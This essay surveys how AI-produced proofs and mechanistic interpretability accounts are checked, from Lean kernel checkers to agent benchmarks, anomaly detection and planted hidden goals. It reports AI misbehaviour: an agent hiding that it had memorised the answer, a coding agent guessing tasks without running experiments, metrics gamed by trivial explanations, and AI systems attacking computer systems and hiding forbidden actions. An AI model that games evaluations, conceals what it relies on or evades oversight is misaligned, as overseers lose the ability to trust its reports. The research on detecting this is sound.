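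The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubts that additional checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing whole proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start either. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a false theorem that anyone believed, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses.

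Mathematicians also worried that an AI under pressure to produce a proof might look for a bug in the checker instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, called this concern theoretical and wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. But AI systems had clearly become good at finding such bugs, so Lean needed better protection either way.

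### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner's first attempt at a better checker justified each of its steps in a simpler logic of sets, separately for every proof. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. His next checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's supervision.

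The proof interprets Lean's types as sets, so a theorem's statement becomes a set and any proof of it that con-leche accepts becomes a member of that set. A contradiction becomes the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. De Moura reports that, even with this guarantee, con-leche executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel on all of Mathlib.

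Claude therefore helped to produce both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. Nobody has to trust Claude's judgement in either case, though, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof.

People still have to trust that con-leche's soundness theorem says what it should and that the official kernel correctly accepted its proof. The theorem also assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. According to Hales, a logic like Lean's can be translated into standard set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. No proof could remove every assumption of this kind, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

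The compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a program a machine can run, could also have bugs. To guard against them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share a bug. The size of Lean projects is also becoming a problem. De Moura mentions one of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that external checkers, as currently run, cannot cope with developments of that size.

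### Scores that a wrong account can earn

Nobody has a sound general checker for mechanistic accounts. Researchers usually accept an account because it scores well on some test, and an author that optimises for the score can get a high one with an incorrect account.

In the slides for his 2024 talk *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Jason Gross calls existing measures "too easy to Goodhart". Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. His example is the brute-force explanation, a trace of everything the model computes, which is perfectly faithful but useless. A human researcher would be unlikely to submit it, but an automated system that optimised only for faithfulness would have no reason to avoid it. Gross proposes grading an account by the length of the proof it supports, which would penalise the brute-force explanation for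 its length.

More ordinary accounts can also score well while being wrong. Suppose a feature responds to the word "shall", and the test consists of 100 contracts that all contain "shall" and 100 recipes that don't. The labels "legal text" and "the word 'shall'" both predict the feature's activity perfectly, so training an AI on such scores wouldn't teach it to prefer the correct label. The mistake would appear only if someone tested a contract without "shall" or a recipe with it.

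*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that one published measure has an extreme form of this weakness. The measure applies to the explanations that language models give of their own answers, not to circuits. A tester makes changes to the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the ones that affected the answer. If a model picks its answers at random and repeats the entire input as its explanation, the explanation mentions every change. The model therefore gets a perfect score, although its explanations contain no information about how it chose its answers.

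The usual scores for feature labels do not always distinguish what a model has learned from what random weights produce. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can score surprisingly close to those trained on a fully trained model. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in public evaluation data that authors could use to inflate their scores, and warns people who base safety claims on such scores.

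### An agent that already knew the answer

Another way to check an AI's account is to see whether the AI reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They chose six circuits of 8 to 64 parts each that researchers had already analysed, including the one for sentences about Mary and John. The agent received a list of the parts and 20 example prompts, and had to work out what each part did. It could look at which words an attention head attended to, swap in activations from other prompts, and write new prompts. It made about 14 tool calls per part on average. Another model, GPT-5, then matched the agent's explanations to the published ones.

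The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but so did a much simpler system in which Claude received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass. The agent's extra experiments did not consistently improve its score.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results. Claude could list the heads by number and describe their roles, so it had evidently learned the published analysis in training. It had not mentioned this when it was supposed to be investigating the circuit. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the analysis.

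To find out how much Claude depended on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Its scores fell sharply once the scrambled share exceeded 70 per cent, so it was not relying on memory alone. Below that level the scores hardly changed, either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern.

The published answers were not always reliable either, so an agent could lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them. One paper described an attention head as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 new texts, the previous word-piece received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

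They therefore propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's output. The test scores a grouping of heads from −1 to 1, and the score is higher when heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. Across five circuits, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The test measures a real property of the network, but it ignores the account's descriptions of what each group does. An account that grouped the heads correctly but swapped the labels of two groups would score the same as one with the correct labels.

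### Why a fault is easier to certify than its absence

Some claims are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, though not every certificate is so easy to check, as the case of the projective plane of order 10 showed.

Evidence that a network has a fault is often very short and easy to check. For example, if an AI reports that a certain prompt makes a model reveal a password, anyone with access to the model can run the prompt. There may be no comparable way to check a report that no prompt does this.

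The colouring problem for Pythagorean triples shows how large the difference can be, because it is easy to turn into a question about a network. Let the inputs say how each number is coloured, with r₃ equal to 1 if 3 is red and 0 if it is blue, and so on. For the triple 3, 4, 5, the network has two units:

max(0, 1 − r₃ − r₄ − r₅)

max(0, r₃ + r₄ + r₅ − 2)

The first unit is 1 only if all three numbers are blue, and the second only if all three are red. Each triple has two such units, so the sum of all the units is the number of single-colour triples.

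The claim "this network never outputs 0" is false for the numbers up to 7,824, and a single colouring proves it false. The claim is true for the numbers up to 7,825, but the certificate that Heule and colleagues produced for it took up 200 terabytes, even though the network still has fewer than 20,000 units. A shorter certificate may exist, but we can't assume that every network has a short one.

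In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that, for networks with units like these, deciding whether any input violates a given condition is NP-complete. This means that a violation is quick to check once found, but a fast method that always found one would also solve a vast range of other difficult search problems. It also means that if every network without a violation had a short, quickly checkable certificate of that fact, the problem classes NP and coNP would be the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

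Finding circuits can be harder still. In 2025 Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the problem are intractable for networks made of MLP layers, some even when an approximate answer would be enough. Proving that a circuit is the smallest one that matches a network on every input requires ruling out all smaller circuits as well as checking all inputs.

Less ambitious questions can be easy to answer. Hadad and colleagues describe a method from Adolfi's paper that finds a circuit with at least one indispensable part. It starts with the whole network, which passes the test for a match, and an empty circuit, which fails. It then tests a circuit halfway between them and keeps halving the gap. With a million parts, this takes about 20 tests. Ensuring that no single part can be removed from the circuit could take on the order of a trillion. Even in the easy case, each test may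 itself be hard if the circuit has to match the network on every input.

Hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular network may still have a short certificate. Mathematics is even harder in the worst case, since no program can decide every mathematical statement, yet people still prove theorems. But mathematicians can choose problems that look manageable and give up on the rest. A company that wants assurance about a model has to verify the network that training produced, unless it is willing to train one that is easier to verify.

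### Networks with a known answer

Without a sound checker, researchers can at least test an AI author on networks whose mechanism they already know. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One, for example, calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". The circuits had 163 parts in total. They told an agent which parts belonged to each circuit, and it had to work out what each part did and what task the whole circuit performed. Two AI judges graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted.

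Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models. They also tried three of these models on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model.

| Model | Category of part correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Task correct | Llama circuit: correct / partly correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 / 2 / 0 |
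| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not tested |

The first column is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the most common of the five categories would have been right for 44 per cent of the parts. The most worrying results are in the last column, where Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the networks with known answers, got seven of the ten parts of the Llama circuit wrong. It often mistook activity that was only correlated with the answer for a cause of it. This is only one circuit, and Khan and colleagues had to work out the reference answers for it themselves. Still, it shows that success on small artificial networks does not guarantee success on a real one.

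They also compared their agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Both used the same Claude model, and each identified the overall task correctly about 77 per cent of the time. But Claude Code intervened on the network's internal parts in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without ever loading the network. Anyone who saw only the final scores would have thought the two agents equally good at identifying what a circuit does.

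### Tests that the author has not seen

Another safeguard is to keep some tests hidden until the AI has finished its account. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a concept, such as the Portuguese language, and asked them to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder. The agents could test features on texts they wrote themselves, but did not see the texts and prompts used for the final evaluation, which included deliberately confusing cases such as English texts about Portuguese.

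Ten agents attempted 20 of these tasks. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at telling texts with the concept from texts without it, against 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The researchers also amplified each feature to see whether this pushed the model's writing towards the concept. On this test the best agent scored 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features. Measuring only when a feature was active would have made the agents look almost as good as the experts. The hidden amplification test showed a weakness, but another AI model graded the resulting text, so this score also depends on a fallible judge.

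Hidden tests make it harder for an author to tailor an account to the evaluation, but only while they stay hidden. An author that receives a score after every attempt and can keep revising will gradually learn what scores well, so the evaluators would need new tests for each attempt.

### Independent teams and predictions made in advance

Human teams can check each other's work, but few have the time. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI grader that reads an interpretability report, runs its code, and tries the findings on new models or data. They tested it on 30 research projects, ten by people and 20 by AI agents. Three of the researchers graded the same projects and found 87 failures. The AI grader found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans had missed. It agreed with them on more than 80 per cent of judgements, but on only around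 45 per cent when it could not run code.

In one case, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the original model. When the grader repeated the work, it got 0.72. The new figure was better, but the agent had used only some of the examples, so its report had not described the experiment accurately. A grader like this can catch broken code, unsupported claims and results that don't repeat, but it can still accept a wrong account if the experiments couldn't distinguish it from the right one.

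A second AI also adds less assurance if it shares the author's mistakes. Claude and GPT-5 come from different companies, but both had apparently learned the published analysis of the Mary-and-John circuit. If that analysis contained an error, they might both repeat it. Lean's kernel and lean4lean shared a bug for a similar reason.

Bai and colleagues also have their grader compare a project's written plan with the code the researchers ran, because an author may quietly switch to a method that gives better results. A stricter version would require the author to record specific predictions before anyone runs the experiment, such as whether each of 20 ablations will change the model's answer. If half of such ablations change it, someone guessing has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right.

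If only 5 per cent of ablations change the network's answer, an author who always predicts "no change" has a 36 per cent chance of being right about all 20 ablations in a test. Somebody other than the author should therefore choose the experiments, and should favour those for which rival accounts predict different results.

Those experiments also have to involve the network's internal parts. An agent that studies only a model's behaviour may predict its answers to new questions well. Barez and colleagues consider such behavioural explanations valuable, but these explanations do not describe the mechanism. Correct predictions of outputs therefore cannot by themselves establish that a mechanistic account is right.

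## What an unreadable result is still good for

Even if researchers could be sure that an unreadable account of a network was correct, they would still need a use for it. Mathematicians have faced a similar problem since November 2026 with the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard on it: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

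### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

A proof can give people knowledge that a statement is true, and it can also give them an understanding of why. The sums of the first few odd numbers show the difference. They are 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which are all squares. To prove that this continues for ever, suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and

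n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

A person or a kernel can check that line without seeing what odd numbers have to do with squares. A picture shows the connection. If n² coins form a square, the next square needs one more coin at the end of each of the n rows, one at the foot of each of the n columns, and one in the corner. That makes 2n + 1 coins, so the odd numbers are the borders of a growing square. Someone who has seen this can guess that cubes behave in a similar way, and they do. The layers that enlarge a cube contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, which add up to 64, or 4³.

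Philosophers disagree about what this kind of understanding is. Boston Review lists several proposals, including being able to reconstruct the plan behind a proof and being able to carry out the reasoning successfully, and the coins help with both.

Knowing only that a theorem is true is useful too. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for whether a number n is prime. Mathematicians later showed that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, the test only has to try the whole numbers up to 2(ln n)² to be certain. For a number with 300 digits, that is fewer than a million trials. Alpöge's release covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which is all this result needs, so anyone can now rely on the limit without understanding the proof.

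### The argument over the Riemann proof

The view that mathematics is mainly for understanding is much older than AI proofs. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, who denied that mathematicians are trying to fill a quota of theorems and measured success by whether the work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. David Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* opens with a shorter version from Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

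De Toffoli and Duede apply a similar standard to the Riemann proof. They think a proof should be intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas, and shareable, so that they can pass those ideas on. Ordinary published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, yet they persuade other mathematicians. The usual explanation is that someone could in principle expand them into formal proofs, which makes the formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-written formal proofs might lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal. They also value intelligible proofs because a reader can in principle check one without taking anybody's word for it.

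That last advantage is smaller than it sounds. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof without trusting Alpöge or Claude, although they have to trust the checkers. Duede and Davey had also argued that a transparent checker is enough for people to know a theorem. The two positions are compatible if a person can know a theorem without having what De Toffoli and Duede would call a proof of it.

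In his August 2026 essay, published three months before the Riemann proof, Tao divides research into five successive stages: someone finds a proof, verifies it, and explains it clearly, then other mathematicians digest and accept it, and finally the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Solving a hard problem used to advance all five stages because people had to develop new ideas to do it, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress. AI can now speed up the first two stages without the others, so Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting results. He suggests that people should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and says a proof nobody can explain "should be viewed as incomplete", even after formal verification.

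By that rule, Alpöge should have waited, since he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. But the theorem was already useful, and others could start working on the proof only once they had it. Sernau and colleagues have already shortened the proof greatly, though that does not necessarily mean anyone understands it.

Max Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, doubts in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that digestion can replace discovery. He argues that mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it themselves. His example is the Jacobian conjecture, that a map turning one list of numbers into another by polynomial formulas can be undone as a whole if it can be undone near every point. In 2026 the AI model Fable found a counterexample for lists of three or more numbers. People can verify it by hand, but seeing where it came from is much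 harder. Tao posted a "digestion" of it, but Weinreich notes that the ideas in it were also AI-generated.

The example shows that a result can be surveyable and still explain very little. It is weaker evidence that reading cannot produce understanding, since most mathematicians learned most of the theorems they know from other people's books. Tao has the narrower worry that a very polished AI text may leave out the apologetic remarks and unusually careful lemmas by which a human author shows readers where the difficulty is. As a young man he struggled through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covering it with frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

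Other people accept the theorem now and expect the understanding to come later. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions from the first days. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand and its ideas to take years to distill. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes predicted mathematicians would probably accept it before anyone understood it. He quoted the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

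*AI is turning math into a science* (Elise Cutts, 2026) compares mathematics done with AI to astronomy. Mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, and AI is separating the two roles. Astronomers often accept that something exists long before they can explain it.

Alpöge's unpublished prose draft may not help much. He had said it was more than 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called that figure a joke and that the real one is 60,000. At two minutes a page, eight hours a day, someone could read the draft in about eight months, but Alpöge had described it as unreadable "slop".

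A proof can also provide understanding without being correct. Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. For example, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem contained a fatal error, but Appel and Haken built on his method almost a century later.

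So the dispute is mostly about what the Riemann proof is worth, and much less about whether the hypothesis is true. Even if Thurston was right about what mathematics is for, people can rely on an unread proof, as premise 1 of the argument by analogy requires, because they only need the theorem.

### A perfect account that explains nothing

A number theorist could still use the 24 lines that state the theorems in the Riemann proof if someone deleted the other 17 million. A mechanistic account has no such statement, so if nobody can read it, a report that every entry has passed its check gives people no further information.

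The brute-force explanation is the extreme case. For the small network that computes the distance between x and y, with both limited to whole numbers from 0 to 9, a full trace would have 100 lines, one for each pair. The line for 5 and 3 would give the activations 2 and 0 and the output 2. Every number is right, so no account could be more faithful. But the trace doesn't contain the idea of distance, and it has no line for the inputs 12 and 4. The sentence "the output is the distance between x and y" is one line long and covers those inputs too. In *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Gross sums up such a trace as "I ran the model".

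The same trace becomes useful once someone asks a definite question about it. For example, a program can scan the 100 lines to check whether the output ever exceeds 9, and find that it never does. The trace is still useless as an explanation, but it proves that theorem, and a person only has to read the theorem.

A readable summary does not solve the problem by itself. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the proof OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so Lean's check did not cover the argument people were reading. Similarly, if an AI wrote a ten-million-entry account of a network and a ten-page summary of it, checking the entries would not establish that the summary was right. Somebody would have to turn the summary's claims into definite questions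 and check those.

### Questions with a readable answer

Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring, auditing, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and controlling behaviour among the applications of mechanistic interpretability. A machine could use an account for any of these without a person reading it. To be useful, the account would have to provide something the network does not, because anyone with the weights can already run the model and see what it does.

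Suppose a bank uses a model to assess mortgage applications and wants to know whether an applicant's postcode ever changes the decision. An AI could search an unreadable account for the answer. A "yes" is easy to confirm, as other faults are, because two applications that differ only in postcode and get different decisions are enough. Confirming a "no" requires a proof that covers every possible application.

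Without a proof, the bank would need evidence that the search rarely misses. Researchers could train 200 models, make half of them depend on the postcode, and ask the AI to pick these out. If it found all 100, its miss rate could still be about 3 per cent, and possibly higher for models that came to depend on the postcode without anyone intending it.

Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a similar exercise at Anthropic, the company he runs. One team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools. This is the right sort of test, but researchers can't estimate a miss rate from one planted fault. To measure what the tools contributed, they would also need to compare many teams that had the tools with many that did not.

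Amodei mentions mortgages for another reason: the law can require lenders to explain their decisions. A correct finding that the model doesn't use postcodes would help the bank, but a rejected applicant would still have no explanation.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Some behaviour, such as deleting a company's backups, is too dangerous to discover by waiting for it to happen. A machine might use an unreadable account of a model to predict whether the model would delete the backups, without the model having access to them. Evidence that the account predicts reliably would have to come from predictions that somebody recorded in advance, on inputs unlike those the account's author had used.

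Two cases described in AI Frontiers show why an explanation needs to be tested on inputs other than those used to find it. In 2021 researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one unit of the language model BERT. When they used another collection of text, the pattern vanished, and quite different sentences activated the unit most. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that carried out one task. Those parts performed worse when the team changed the task's format slightly, which suggests that the explanation was incomplete.

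Overall accuracy is a poor score for such predictions when failures are rare, because someone who always predicts success will nearly always be right. A better score would count how many failures the account predicts and how many false warnings it gives. The account should also beat a forecaster who sees only the model's past answers, which the tools Karvonen and colleagues tested did not.

### Editing a model

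People can also use an account to change a model. A well-known example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. The edit worked, and it also shows how far the effects of changing one feature can spread.

An edit's side effects can be hard to notice. Suppose someone removes the unit max(0, y − x) from the small distance network and then tests it only on inputs where x is larger than y. The network still gives 2 for the inputs 5 and 3, and it passes every other test. But for 3 and 7 it now gives 0 instead of 4. Evidence that an edit is safe therefore has to include tests on inputs that the edit should not affect, chosen by someone looking for damage.

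A successful edit is weak evidence for the account that suggested it, because people can edit models without a mechanistic account. In their AI Frontiers article, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott favour representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many units without tracing how individual parts produce them. They report that it has made models more honest, harder to attack, and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. To be stronger evidence, an edit based on an unreadable account would have to do better than representation engineering, or than changing the model's instructions.

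### Flagging unusual computation

Gross's slides list mechanistic anomaly detection among the reasons for studying mechanisms. This method records how a network normally produces a certain kind of output, then raises an alarm when the network produces that output differently. Suppose a model usually approves a payment because the invoice matches an order. If it approves one while the features for matching are inactive, something else must have led to the approval. A program can make this comparison across millions of features, so nobody has to read the account.

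The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a model handles 10 million requests a day and ten of them involve something dangerous. A detector that catches nine of the ten and raises an alarm on 0.1 per cent of ordinary requests would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, or roughly 1,100 for each real one. If people can review 500 alarms a day, the false-alarm rate has to fall below 0.005 per cent.

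Reviewers would also have trouble judging each case, because an unreadable account does not show what was unusual. They would have to rely on the request and the answer, which might look normal. Unusual computation can also be harmless, for example when a user writes in a rare language.

To test a detector, researchers could plant hidden triggers in models and measure how many the detector catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. They should also run simpler monitors on the same cases. When Google DeepMind researchers made such a comparison, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. That result was one reason they gave the method lower priority.

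### Whether people could read an account after all

All of these uses would be easier if people could read the account, but Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that they ever will. A modern model's weights fill terabytes and a paragraph fills less than a kilobyte, so an explanation short enough to keep in mind would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If such an explanation existed, they argue, the model itself could probably be much simpler. An explanation that keeps only the main patterns also loses the edge cases, where many of the dangers are. They recommend studying models as meteorologists study weather, without following each molecule, and point out that a model often behaves much the same after someone removes whole layers.

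The argument about size works against an account that a person could hold in mind all at once, but it has less force against one that people could consult like an encyclopedia, without reading it all. An unreadable account could also keep every edge case, so the objection that edge cases get lost doesn't apply to it.

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes the most optimistic recent case for readable accounts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers were wrong to think single units usually mix unrelated concepts. In InceptionV1, an older image model, almost none of the units in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent did.

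Cammarata found something similar in a language model, Qwen3-32B. A preliminary audit counted "neuron poles", presumably the positive and negative sides of each unit. About 90 per cent had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of units, even by its most generous measure. He explains many of the apparent mixtures as units that began with one concept and expanded to neighbouring ones. One unit first detected "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself".

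He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if they are right, a full account has to describe how the units work together as well as label each one. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million units in its MLP blocks, so 2 per cent is still more than 30,000. But people could read the account one unit at a time, without a replacement network that might leave things out. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire.

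### What the laboratories now aim for

In April 2025 Amodei set out an ambitious goal for interpretability, an "MRI for AI" that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He argued mainly that a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about its intentions, so people need to look inside. He also acknowledged that much work remained, since Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought that even a small model might have a billion or more.

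Eight months later Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for more modest goals. They proposed working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and have results that people can check. To study hidden goals, for instance, researchers might plant one in a model and see which methods find it. They advise starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. This approach makes it much easier to notice when an impressive account is useless. But a method may do well on planted goals and still miss one that arose in training.

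Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey gives several reasons in the update of 3 December 2026. One is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

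The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Both involve specific questions, often about a single event, that an investigator can try to answer without a complete account. Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work needs soon, so the change of priorities is not evidence that a complete account is impossible.

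Some of the team's newer tools aim to produce readable results straight away. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improvement to the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each activation changes slightly. For example, if an output is 3a − 2b, its Jacobian is 3 and −2. The lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts to get one table for each layer, which researchers can apply to a new text's activations. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might represent "Texas" before it answers "Austin", and such a lens could show that intermediate step.

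Some positions give very noisy tables that spoil the average. The improved version sorts the activations into clusters, fits a table to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In the team's tests, it found the intermediate concepts more reliably, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activations, or "thoughts", into readable text. Investigators could test such a translation by changing the activations and checking whether the text and the model's behaviour change to match. Without such tests, they could not tell whether a fluent translation was accurate or made up.
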